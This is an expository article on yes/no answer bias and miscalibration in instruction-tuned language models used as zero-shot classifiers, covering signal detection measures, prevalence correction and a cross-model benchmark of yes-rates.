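# Yes/no classification by instruction-tuned language models: positive-answer bias and miscalibration across model families

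## How a language model answers a yes/no question, and how its bias is measured

A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build such models mainly for conversation and coding, but many people also use them to sort texts. They show the model a social-media post, ask "Is this hateful? Yes or no", and store the answer as a label. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets an instruction but no labelled examples in the prompt and no training for the task. It suits projects with little labelled data or a changing list of labels. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, note that small models trained for one task often still do better, though the gap is shrinking.

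A model used this way can have an answer bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the item's content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

Most of these classifiers are instruction-tuned models. A developer first trains a base model to predict text (pretraining), then trains it further to follow requests and answer as an assistant (post-training). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

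### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then passes them through several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position in the prompt. The state at each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model computes its answer from the final layer's state at the last position, so information it extracts from the post can affect the answer only if it reaches that position.

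For the first token of its answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.52 and "No" gets 0.31. The remaining 0.17 is spread over all other tokens, including other spellings of the two words and openings such as "As", which could begin "As an AI model I cannot...". *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) follows the usual practice of adding up the probabilities of all the spellings of each answer and discarding the rest. The remainder can be large, especially in base models. Laubrock found that two Gemma 3 base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two answer words for one set of true/false questions.

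Two numbers summarise the contest between the words:

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

In the example the log-odds are about 0.52 and the score is about 0.63. The two carry the same information, since log-odds of zero correspond to a score of exactly 0.5. If the software always picks the likelier word, the model answers yes whenever the log-odds exceed zero. (If the software draws a word at random according to the probabilities, the same item gets a yes about 63% of the time.)

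The cut-off is therefore not set for the task. It sits at zero, where yes and no are equally likely, and training on other text, for other purposes, determined which items fall on each side. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. The model was strongly biased, in a direction that depended on the question. Asked about "No Finding", the label for a normal film, it answered no every time. Asked about "Support Devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, it answered yes for 99.4% of the films that had them, but also for 89% of the films that did not.

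Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the probabilities at the answer depend on that text. Wienholt and colleagues expect the text to push the probabilities heavily towards one word. Researchers who want clean scores often switch the reasoning off, as Cook and Song did for all eleven of their models. Much of what is known about scores and cut-offs therefore concerns models that answer without reasoning first.

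### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

Call an item positive if it really has the property in question and negative if it does not. The true positive rate (TPR, also sensitivity or recall) is the share of positives that get a yes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that get a yes. The yes-rate is the share of all items that get a yes, and the base rate is the share of items that really are positive. One equation ties them together:

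yes-rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, splits the two error rates into an ability and a tendency. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Each item produces some amount of evidence, and the judge answers yes when the evidence passes a criterion. Positives produce more evidence on average than negatives, but the two bell curves overlap, so any criterion lets some negatives through or shuts some positives out. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve (z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1), the measures are:

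d' = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The first, d', measures discrimination, which is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. A d' of zero means that the judge cannot tell positives from negatives. The criterion c gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative when the judge leans towards yes and positive when it leans towards no. Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses.

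Take 1,000 posts, half of them hateful, and two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts labelled hateful (of 500) | 475 | 325 |
| Harmless posts labelled hateful (of 500) | 300 | about 78 |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| FPR | 0.60 | 0.157 |
| Yes-rate | 77.5% | about 40% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | about 75% |
| d' | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| c | −0.95 | +0.31 |

The two models have the same d', so B's higher accuracy is due entirely to its cut-off. If each model's cut-off were moved to the midpoint, both would reach an accuracy of about 76%.

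*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a real pair of models like this on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on examples that need the tool and examples that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. The positive response can also be something other than the word "yes". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm.

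When the scores are available, a researcher can plot TPR against FPR at every cut-off. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ordering, and it does not depend on the default cut-off. Under the bell-curve assumptions it equals Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, which gives about 0.84 for both A and B.

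The X-ray study shows why AUROC is useful. A model that answers no to every film has a TPR and an FPR of zero, and researchers by convention give it a d' of zero, as if it could not distinguish the films at all. MedGemma's AUROC for normal films was 0.921. When Wienholt and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.005, a value they chose on separate films, the model correctly identified 94.5% of the normal films and correctly rejected 69.6% of the others.

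If a company's interface returns only text, without a score, the classifier can be measured at only one cut-off. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, get around this by having the model compare items in pairs and rating the items the way chess players are rated. They can then calculate an AUROC from the ranking, but the method takes many more queries.

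The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of positives and negatives. A more serious problem is that d' is independent of the cut-off only if the two bell curves are equally wide, and for language models they may well not be. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions, comparing the evidence behind right and wrong answers. It found unequal widths in every condition, more so in the two instruction-tuned models than in the base model. That task differs from classification, but the X-ray figures also suggest unequal widths. For "Support Devices", the formula gives a d' of about 1.3 at the default cut-off and about 1.6 at the adjusted one, from the same scores on the same films. Small differences in d' between models with very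 different yes-rates should therefore be given little weight.

Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion c computed from yes/no labels also depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. If harmless posts full of swearing replace the harmless posts about gardening, the same model will produce more false alarms and a lower c. Comparing two models' criteria is therefore risky unless both were tested on the same items.

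### Why the yes-rate alone proves little

Suppose a model labels 78% of a batch of posts as hateful. If half the batch is hateful, the model is behaving roughly like Model A, wrongly flagging 300 harmless posts per thousand in the batch. If the batch consists of posts that users had already reported, and 78% of them are hateful, a perfect classifier would also label 78% as hateful.

The trap works in the other direction too. Give Model B a batch in which 90% of the posts are hateful and it answers yes to about 60% of them. Most of its answers are now yes, yet its cut-off has not moved and it still misses 35% of the hateful posts. A yes-rate becomes evidence of bias only next to a base rate, and even a perfect match between the two is weak reassurance, since a coin toss matches a balanced set. (Where positives are rare, a modest FPR is enough to make most yes answers wrong.)

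Without labels, yes-rates can still show that models differ. If two models see the same items and one answers yes twice as often, at least one of them is answering yes too often or too rarely, but we can't tell which from the yes-rates alone.

### Three things "positive bias" can mean

A negative c shows that a model readily gives the positive label, but not why, and researchers use "positive bias" for at least three different causes.

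A model can be biased toward the word "Yes" itself, giving that token a higher probability than "No" whatever the two words stand for. Models can also favor one of two arbitrary labels. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) had models answer A or B and swapped which letter meant true. The swap had a large enough effect that the paper assigns the letters at random in all its experiments.

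Another is a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence and have studied in people for decades. Someone with this tendency will agree that the weather is good and, asked differently, that it is bad. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same and found that rephrasing a question as yes/no changes their answers significantly.

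The remaining cause is that the model defines the category too broadly. It counts insults, swearing or any mention of a minority as hateful where the annotators did not. The objection here is to the standard itself, which the model applies consistently.

Changing the question can, in principle, separate these causes. If the question is "Is this post harmless?" instead of "Is this post hateful?", a model with too broad a notion of hate will answer no too often, because it still classifies harmless posts as hateful. A model that favors the word yes, or that tends to affirm whatever it is asked, will still answer yes too often and so let hateful posts through. These last two tendencies can be separated by keeping the question and changing the answer labels, so that A means "hateful" for half the items and B does for the other half. The preference for a word then averages out, but the tendency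 to affirm remains. A single measurement of c does not separate any of these biases. Dong and colleagues write that the criterion "collects every bias in the response", and they reverse the wording of their questions to split it.

The distinction also affects what a new cut-off can correct. If a model prefers one answer word equally strongly on every item, the preference adds the same amount to every item's log-odds, which shifts c but doesn't change the order of the items. Too broad a notion of hate may have the same effect if the model ranks posts as the labellers would but sets its threshold too low. But if the model treats swearing as evidence of hate and the labellers do not, harmless posts that contain swearing will rank above politely worded hateful ones, d' will fall, and no cut-off can correct the order. Laubrock makes the general point that a bias towards one answer shifts the criterion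 equally for all texts and cannot make the evidence stronger for the wrong class than for the right one.

### A wrong cut-off and a miscalibrated score

A model's scores are calibrated if, among all items scored 0.8, 80% are positive, and likewise at every other value. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts items into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of positives in each bin. Some papers also use "calibration" to mean estimating a model's preference for each answer regardless of the item's content and removing it from the scores, which is better called label-prior correction.

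A model with perfectly calibrated scores can still give the wrong answers if its cut-off doesn't suit the task. The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends acting whenever the probability exceeds k/(k + b), where b is the benefit of acting when it is right and k is the harm of acting when it is wrong. If catching a case in a screening test does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the cut-off is 0.1. A calibrated model that answers yes only above 0.5 will then miss every case that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

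The reverse happens when scores are too extreme. Tripling the log-odds of calibrated scores turns 0.6 into 0.77 and 0.8 into 0.98. No item crosses 0.5 and no two items change places, so every answer, the yes-rate, d', c and the AUROC stay the same, but the probabilities are no longer accurate. (Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, does the opposite by dividing the log-odds by a constant.) Post-training seems to make probabilities too extreme in a similar way. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined replies that began with a wrong word even though the right answer had substantial probability. In base models the wrong word's probability stayed near 0.30 at every size, whereas in instruction-tuned models it rose with size. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found overconfidence in every "decision model" it tested, a type built to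 return probabilities instead of text, and more of it in two GPT-6 models.

Adding a constant to every log-odds spoils both, and so does a change of population. Scores calibrated on a balanced test set are too high for a stream of posts in which one in five is hateful. An item that scored 0.5 on the test set should score 0.2 in that stream.

This makes it easy to misread a tuned cut-off. For calibrated scores, the sum of sensitivity and specificity (one minus the FPR) is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate, so the best cut-off by this measure is below 0.5 for any finding present in fewer than half the films. Wienholt and colleagues found best cut-offs below 0.5 for 11 of 13 chest findings and interpret this as a bias towards negative answers, but the direction alone is weak evidence of bias. A cut-off far from the base rate can be strong evidence that the scores are miscalibrated.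 For example, a best cut-off of 0.005 would fit calibrated scores only if about one film in 200 were normal, and a sensitivity of 0.945 is impossible with so few normal films in a test set of 668 images.

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful classifier. If every item in a balanced set gets a score of 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't separate the yes items from the no items. Cacioli makes the same point about models whose confidence matches their accuracy. Cook and Song found a milder version of this problem. Of the methods they compared, asking a model to state its confidence in words, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", gave the best calibration overall, but it was significantly worse than reading the token probabilities at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

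## What a high yes-rate does to precision and to estimates of how common something is

Half the posts in the batch used to test models A and B were hateful. Policy violations are usually much rarer. If the share were 5% and both models' error rates stayed the same, 1,000 posts would include 50 hateful and 950 harmless ones. Model A would catch about 48 of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 570 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 8% of its yes answers would be correct.

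With p for the base rate, the general formula for precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) is:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision when 50% are hateful | 61% | 81% |
| Precision when 5% are hateful | 8% | 18% |
| Share labelled hateful when 50% are | 78% | 40% |
| Share labelled hateful when 5% are | 62% | 18% |

The same formula is easier to follow in odds. A yes multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by TPR/FPR, which is about 1.6 for Model A and 4.1 for Model B. At a base rate of 5% the odds start at 1 to 19, so a yes has to multiply them by 19 before it is as likely to be right as wrong. A model that catches 95% of hateful posts can reach that factor of 19 only if it flags no more than 5% of harmless ones. A yes from Model B is more reliable than one from Model A because Model B's stricter cut-off removes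 about three quarters of the false alarms and only about a third of the hits.

### Counting with a biased classifier

Many researchers don't need to know which posts are hateful, only how many. The obvious estimate is the yes-rate, q. The equation that ties it to the two error rates can be rearranged as:

q = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

With no hateful posts at all, Model A would still report 60% hate, nearly as much as the 62% it reports when 5% of posts are hateful. The estimates also change little when the true rate changes. If hate doubles from 5% to 10%, Model A's estimate rises from about 62% to 64%, and Model B's from 18% to 21%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about comparing two populations. The difference the classifier reports is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J.

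False alarms raise the yes-rate and misses lower it. They cancel at only one base rate, FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The yes-rate overstates the true share below that base rate and understates it above. This crossover is 92% for Model A and 31% for Model B. A model that leans towards no can therefore still overcount something rare. Model B leans towards no by the criterion c, but when the true share of hate is 5%, its yes-rate is more than three times as high.

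The effect can be large in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied language models to 2,977 UK police incident logs. The models found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After an adjustment for the errors that human reviewers had found, the estimate was 5.0%. (These models had task-specific training, so they were not zero-shot classifiers.)

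### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for p:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which dealt with medical tests. For Model A it gives (0.6175 − 0.60) / 0.35 = 5%, which is correct.

Researchers can only estimate the FPR from hand-labelled examples, and for Model A a small error in that estimate greatly changes the corrected figure. With an estimate of 0.58 instead of 0.60, the corrected figure doubles to about 10%. With 0.62, it is slightly negative. This happens because the numerator is a small difference between two large numbers, and dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in it.

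Estimating Model A's FPR to within 0.02 takes about 2,300 hand-labelled harmless posts. If someone hand-labels 2,400 randomly chosen posts and uses them to correct Model A's count over millions of others, the corrected estimate of the share of hateful posts still has a 95% margin of about ±5.5 percentage points. Counting the hateful posts in the same hand-labelled sample gives a margin of about ±0.9 points, so it is better to use the sample alone, without Model A.

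Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected model beats the hand labels alone, assuming model labels are free. By their formula, a classifier with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both even at a base rate of 50%, and about 96% at a base rate of 5%. They checked seven models against human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. None met the threshold, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it.

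Epidemiologists face the same problem even with much more accurate tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an HIV survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 5.3% tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The error is that large mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people known to be uninfected. In a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of 3,330 volunteers tested positive. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020), the first version of the study estimated specificity from 371 known negatives, three of whom had tested positive. That result is compatible with a true FPR from about 0.2% to 2.3%, so every positive in the survey could have been false. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology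 Tests* (2020) also found that the data alone could not rule out a prevalence of zero.

Small validation sets are common with language models too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not similar. The model's estimated false positive rate of 3.2% comes from three errors among 94 pairs. Where the raw share of similar pairs is below 3.2%, the paper sets the corrected share to zero, which avoids a negative number but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

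An alternative, prediction-powered inference, measures how far the model's yes-rate exceeds the true share in a hand-labelled sample, then subtracts that excess from the yes-rate elsewhere. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples when the hand-labelled examples come from the same population as the rest. A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they carry little information, so a bad classifier harms the estimate less.

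The condition about the population matters, however. On a balanced validation set, Model A's yes-rate exceeds the true rate by 27.5 points. Subtracting that from its 62% yes-rate on the stream where 5% of the content is hate gives a "corrected" share of 34%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 5%, because a change in the base rate alone doesn't change the TPR or FPR. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

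But it fails if the error rates change, for instance because the harmless posts in the new stream are harder to tell from hateful ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a case in which two judge models graded biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw grades put it about 12 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With one judge, the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

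### Rare categories

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with these problems. Pinterest uses it to estimate the share of users' views that goes to content breaking a given policy. Each day, the system draws a sample that favours widely seen and risky items, and a language model labels each one. The system then reweights the items to correct for the uneven sampling.

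Their analysis of label error starts from the same equation, written as a relative error:

(q − p) / p = FPR / p − (1 − TPR + FPR)

Missed violations affect only the second term. If a model misses half of them, the estimate falls by half, however rare they are. The false-alarm term is divided by p, so its effect grows without limit as violations get rarer. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model catches 90% of them with an FPR of 0.1%, the estimate is 90% too high and about half of the detections are false. An FPR of 1% (99% specificity) would look excellent in a benchmark table, but at this base rate it would make the estimate roughly ten times too high and therefore useless for counting.

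Pinterest tunes its prompts for the lowest false-positive rate (FPR) that still leaves acceptable recall. It treats a sudden rise in the measured rate of a violation as suspect until staff have relabelled the sample and experts have checked the most influential positives. By default it publishes the uncorrected rate, but it switches to the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It samples validation items the same way as the content it measures, because an FPR from a convenient test set may not match the FPR on widely viewed content.

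Dobi and colleagues also compared current models with a single human reviewer, using labels settled by policy experts. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer and had an FPR 3.3 points higher. GPT-5.4 caught 8 points fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer, both with an FPR 2.7 points lower. The test sets presumably hold more borderline material than the daily stream, so the FPR gaps should be smaller in use. Still, a gap of even one point between two models would be ten times the prevalence of a violation that makes up 0.1% of views, so switching models could look like a sharp rise or fall in violations.

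Another option is to estimate prevalence within a subset where the category is more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus, which occur in about one report in a thousand. It applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports the classifier had already flagged, where the apparent prevalence was about a thousand times higher. This keeps the correction stable but can't recover cases the classifier didn't flag.

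### When the labels are used to test something else

Hospitals want to test diagnostic models on large collections of scans, and a language model can supply the reference labels by reading the radiologists' reports. The language model's mistakes then count against the diagnostic model. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this effect with 10,000 artificial cases. They varied disease prevalence from 10% to 90% and independently varied the labeller's sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%. They then scored diagnostic models of known quality against the labels, with 5,000 random trials per setting.

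A perfect diagnostic model will appear to miss cases if it is scored against a labeller that finds every real case but has a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 patients with a disease prevalence of 10%, there are 1,000 real cases, and the labeller adds 900 false ones. The diagnostic model correctly classifies those 900 as negative, but they count as misses, so its apparent sensitivity is 1,000/1,900, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but that would produce 69%.) At a prevalence of 30%, the same labeller adds only 700 false cases to 3,000 real ones, and the apparent sensitivity is 81%. The apparent specificity barely changes in either case. When disease is common, the greater problem is a labeller that misses cases, which sharply lowers the apparent specificity.

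Chavoshi and colleagues also tested a diagnostic model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. When the labeller's specificity was below 95% at a prevalence of 10%, or below 93% at a prevalence of 30%, every simulated estimate of the model's sensitivity was too low, even in the best case, where the model's mistakes overlapped with the labeller's as much as possible. They advise writing prompts for high specificity when a finding is rare and for high sensitivity when it is common. With labels from a labeller like Model A at a prevalence of 10%, a perfect diagnostic model would appear to have a sensitivity of 15%.

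### Why accuracy and F1 can hide the bias

Studies of zero-shot classifiers often report only accuracy or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Accuracy and F1 both depend on the test set's base rate, and at some base rates a classifier can score higher by favouring one answer.

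| | Base rate | Model A | Model B | Always yes | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5% | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 |
| F1 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F1 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | any | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy favours whichever answer is more common in the test set. F1 does not count correct "no" answers, so a program that always answers yes scores 0.67 on a balanced set. On that set, F1 ranks Model A above Model B, but accuracy ranks Model B higher.

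Developers can also bias a classifier towards positive answers by choosing the cut-off that maximises F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier gives every item the same score, labelling everything positive maximises expected F1, whatever the base rate. For calibrated scores, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach, so it never exceeds 0.5 and is lowest for the weakest classifiers. If the highest possible F1 is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.15.

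Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which doesn't change with the base rate and equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's J. In one of their cases, 8.3% of responses broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses, while a second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy. They wanted a judge that could rank models by how often they break rules, and a high J matters most for that. A moderator who has to act on each flag might well choose the second judge, since 41% of its flags were correct, compared with 32% of the first judge's.

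## Benchmarks with known answers: how yes-rates differ between families and sizes

Comparing answer biases across models requires giving them all the same items, with correct answers that leave little room for opinion. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) introduces such a set and tests 29 models on it. The items are short logic problems about the words "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that Savir is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not.

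The set has 14,320 prompts and covers thirteen patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. The questions come in five forms: "Is it true that...?", "Is it correct that...?", "Is it valid to conclude that...?", "Does it follow that...?" and a direct question such as "Is it probable that...?". Each form also has a negated version ("Is it false that...?"), which reverses the correct answer. "Yes" is therefore correct for half the prompts, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

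### Bias and floor

Hasan and colleagues sort the items into four cells, according to whether the inference is valid and whether the question is negated. They average the accuracy in the two cells where yes is right and in the two where no is right, and derive two measures:

Acc(Yes) = ½ [accuracy on valid affirmative items + accuracy on invalid negated items]

Acc(No) = ½ [accuracy on valid negated items + accuracy on invalid affirmative items]

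bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)

floor = the smaller of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No)

A model that always answers yes has a bias of +1 and a floor of 0. Random guessing gives a bias of 0 and a floor of 0.5.

The bias translates directly into a yes-rate. With yes as the positive label, Acc(Yes) is the true positive rate and, for a model that never abstains, 1 − Acc(No) is the false positive rate. If the four cells count equally, the base rate is one half, so:

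yes-rate = ½ Acc(Yes) + ½ [1 − Acc(No)] = ½ (1 + bias)

A bias of +0.84 means a yes-rate of 92%. If a model gives neither answer on a share u of each kind of item, the yes-rate is ½ (1 + bias − u). The table uses this formula where it makes a difference. The floor is the lower of the two accuracies in each row.

| Model | Acc(Yes) | Acc(No) | Bias | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.94 | 0.10 | +0.84 | 92% |
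| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.74 | 0.21 | +0.53 | 76% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.84 | −0.57 | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.40 | +0.28 | 64% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.38 | 0.77 | −0.39 | 30% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | −0.17 | 41% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.58 | 0.41 | +0.16 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.88 | 0.13 | +0.74 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.19 | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.59 | +0.03 | 51% |
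| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.23 | 0.90 | −0.66 | 16% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.47 | 0.66 | −0.19 | 40% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.61 | 0.74 | −0.13 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.87 | −0.20 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.39 | 0.00 | +0.39 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.90 | 0.07 | +0.82 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95 | 0.22 | +0.73 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.51 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.47 | +0.03 | 44% |
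| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.64 | +0.10 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.82 | −0.25 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.34 | 33% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.59 | 0.82 | −0.23 | 38% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.53 | 0.85 | −0.32 | 34% |

Of the 29 models, 15 lean towards yes and 14 towards no. The four strongest biases all favour yes, but several models lean heavily towards no. Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of a model's bias. Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 0.6B and Qwen 3 4B all score between 53% and 57%, but their yes-rates are 60%, 92% and 22% respectively.

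DeepSeek-R1 7B answered neither yes nor no on 61.5% of the items and almost always answered yes on the rest. Its bias of +0.39 therefore understates how one-sided its answers were.

Only nine of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5, led by Gemma 4 31B at 0.675 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. The correlation between the floor and the size of the bias is −0.82, but much of that is arithmetic, because the floor equals balanced accuracy minus half the size of the bias. At the same balanced accuracy, a more biased model has a lower floor. The correlation between balanced accuracy and the size of the bias, calculated from the published results, is only about −0.3. For example, DeepSeek-R1 32B is far more biased than Gemma 3 12B (+0.73 against −0.02), yet its balanced accuracy is higher (0.58 against 0.53). A low floor shows that a model's answers are unreliable as they stand, but it doesn't show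 that the model can't tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

Classification prompts usually ask affirmative questions, and the strongest models perform much better on those. On affirmative questions, Gemma 4 31B is right on 98% of both valid and invalid inferences. Its lean towards no comes from negated questions, which language models in general handle poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 is also nearly even on affirmative questions, with 89% of valid and 87% of invalid inferences judged correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans more towards yes on these questions, accepting 99% of valid inferences but rejecting only 65% of invalid ones.

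The weakest models are also biased on affirmative questions. Qwen 3 0.6B accepts 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejects only 3% of the invalid ones. When Hasan and colleagues recomputed the floor from affirmative questions alone, they found ten models above 0.5 instead of nine, so negation cannot be the main source of the biases.

### What size predicts

Within the Qwen 3 family, the bias shrinks as the models grow, but it keeps changing direction. From the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the values are +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. The rank correlation between model size and the strength of the bias is −0.89. With only six models, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

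The drop at 4B is harder to interpret because Hasan and colleagues restricted Qwen 3 4B's output to "yes" or "no". Without this restriction, the model failed to give a plain yes or no on up to 96% of the prompts. They point out that the model could still choose either word. But the figure then describes which word the model picks when it would otherwise have written something else, and that may differ from the yes/no bias of a model that answers freely.

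The other families are less regular. In Gemma 3 the bias rises from +0.16 at 270M to +0.74 at 1B, then falls to almost zero at 12B and 27B. All four Gemma 4 models lean towards no, and the smallest leans by far the most. For DeepSeek-R1 the rank correlation between size and bias is +0.50, so the bias tends to be stronger in larger models. But three models are too few to show a trend, especially when one of them left most questions unanswered.

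Models of the same size can be biased in opposite directions. At 8B, Granite 3.2 has a bias of −0.60, Llama 3.1 of +0.03, Qwen 3 of +0.28 and Aya Expanse of +0.34. At around 32B, the bias ranges from −0.20 for Gemma 4 to +0.73 for DeepSeek-R1. Replacing a model with another of the same size may therefore change the yes-rate.

The bias also varies with the difficulty of the item. On the easiest pattern, inferring "might" from "probably", 28 of the 29 models lean towards yes. The models split on the two hardest patterns. On the fallacy that two things will probably both happen because each is probable, 13 lean towards yes and 16 towards no. On inferring "probably" from "might", 12 lean towards yes and 17 towards no. The average bias is also stronger on these two patterns than on the easiest one. Hasan and colleagues conclude that a model's lean largely determines its answer on hard items. If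 this holds for other tasks, two models that agree on obvious cases of hate speech could still differ widely on borderline ones.

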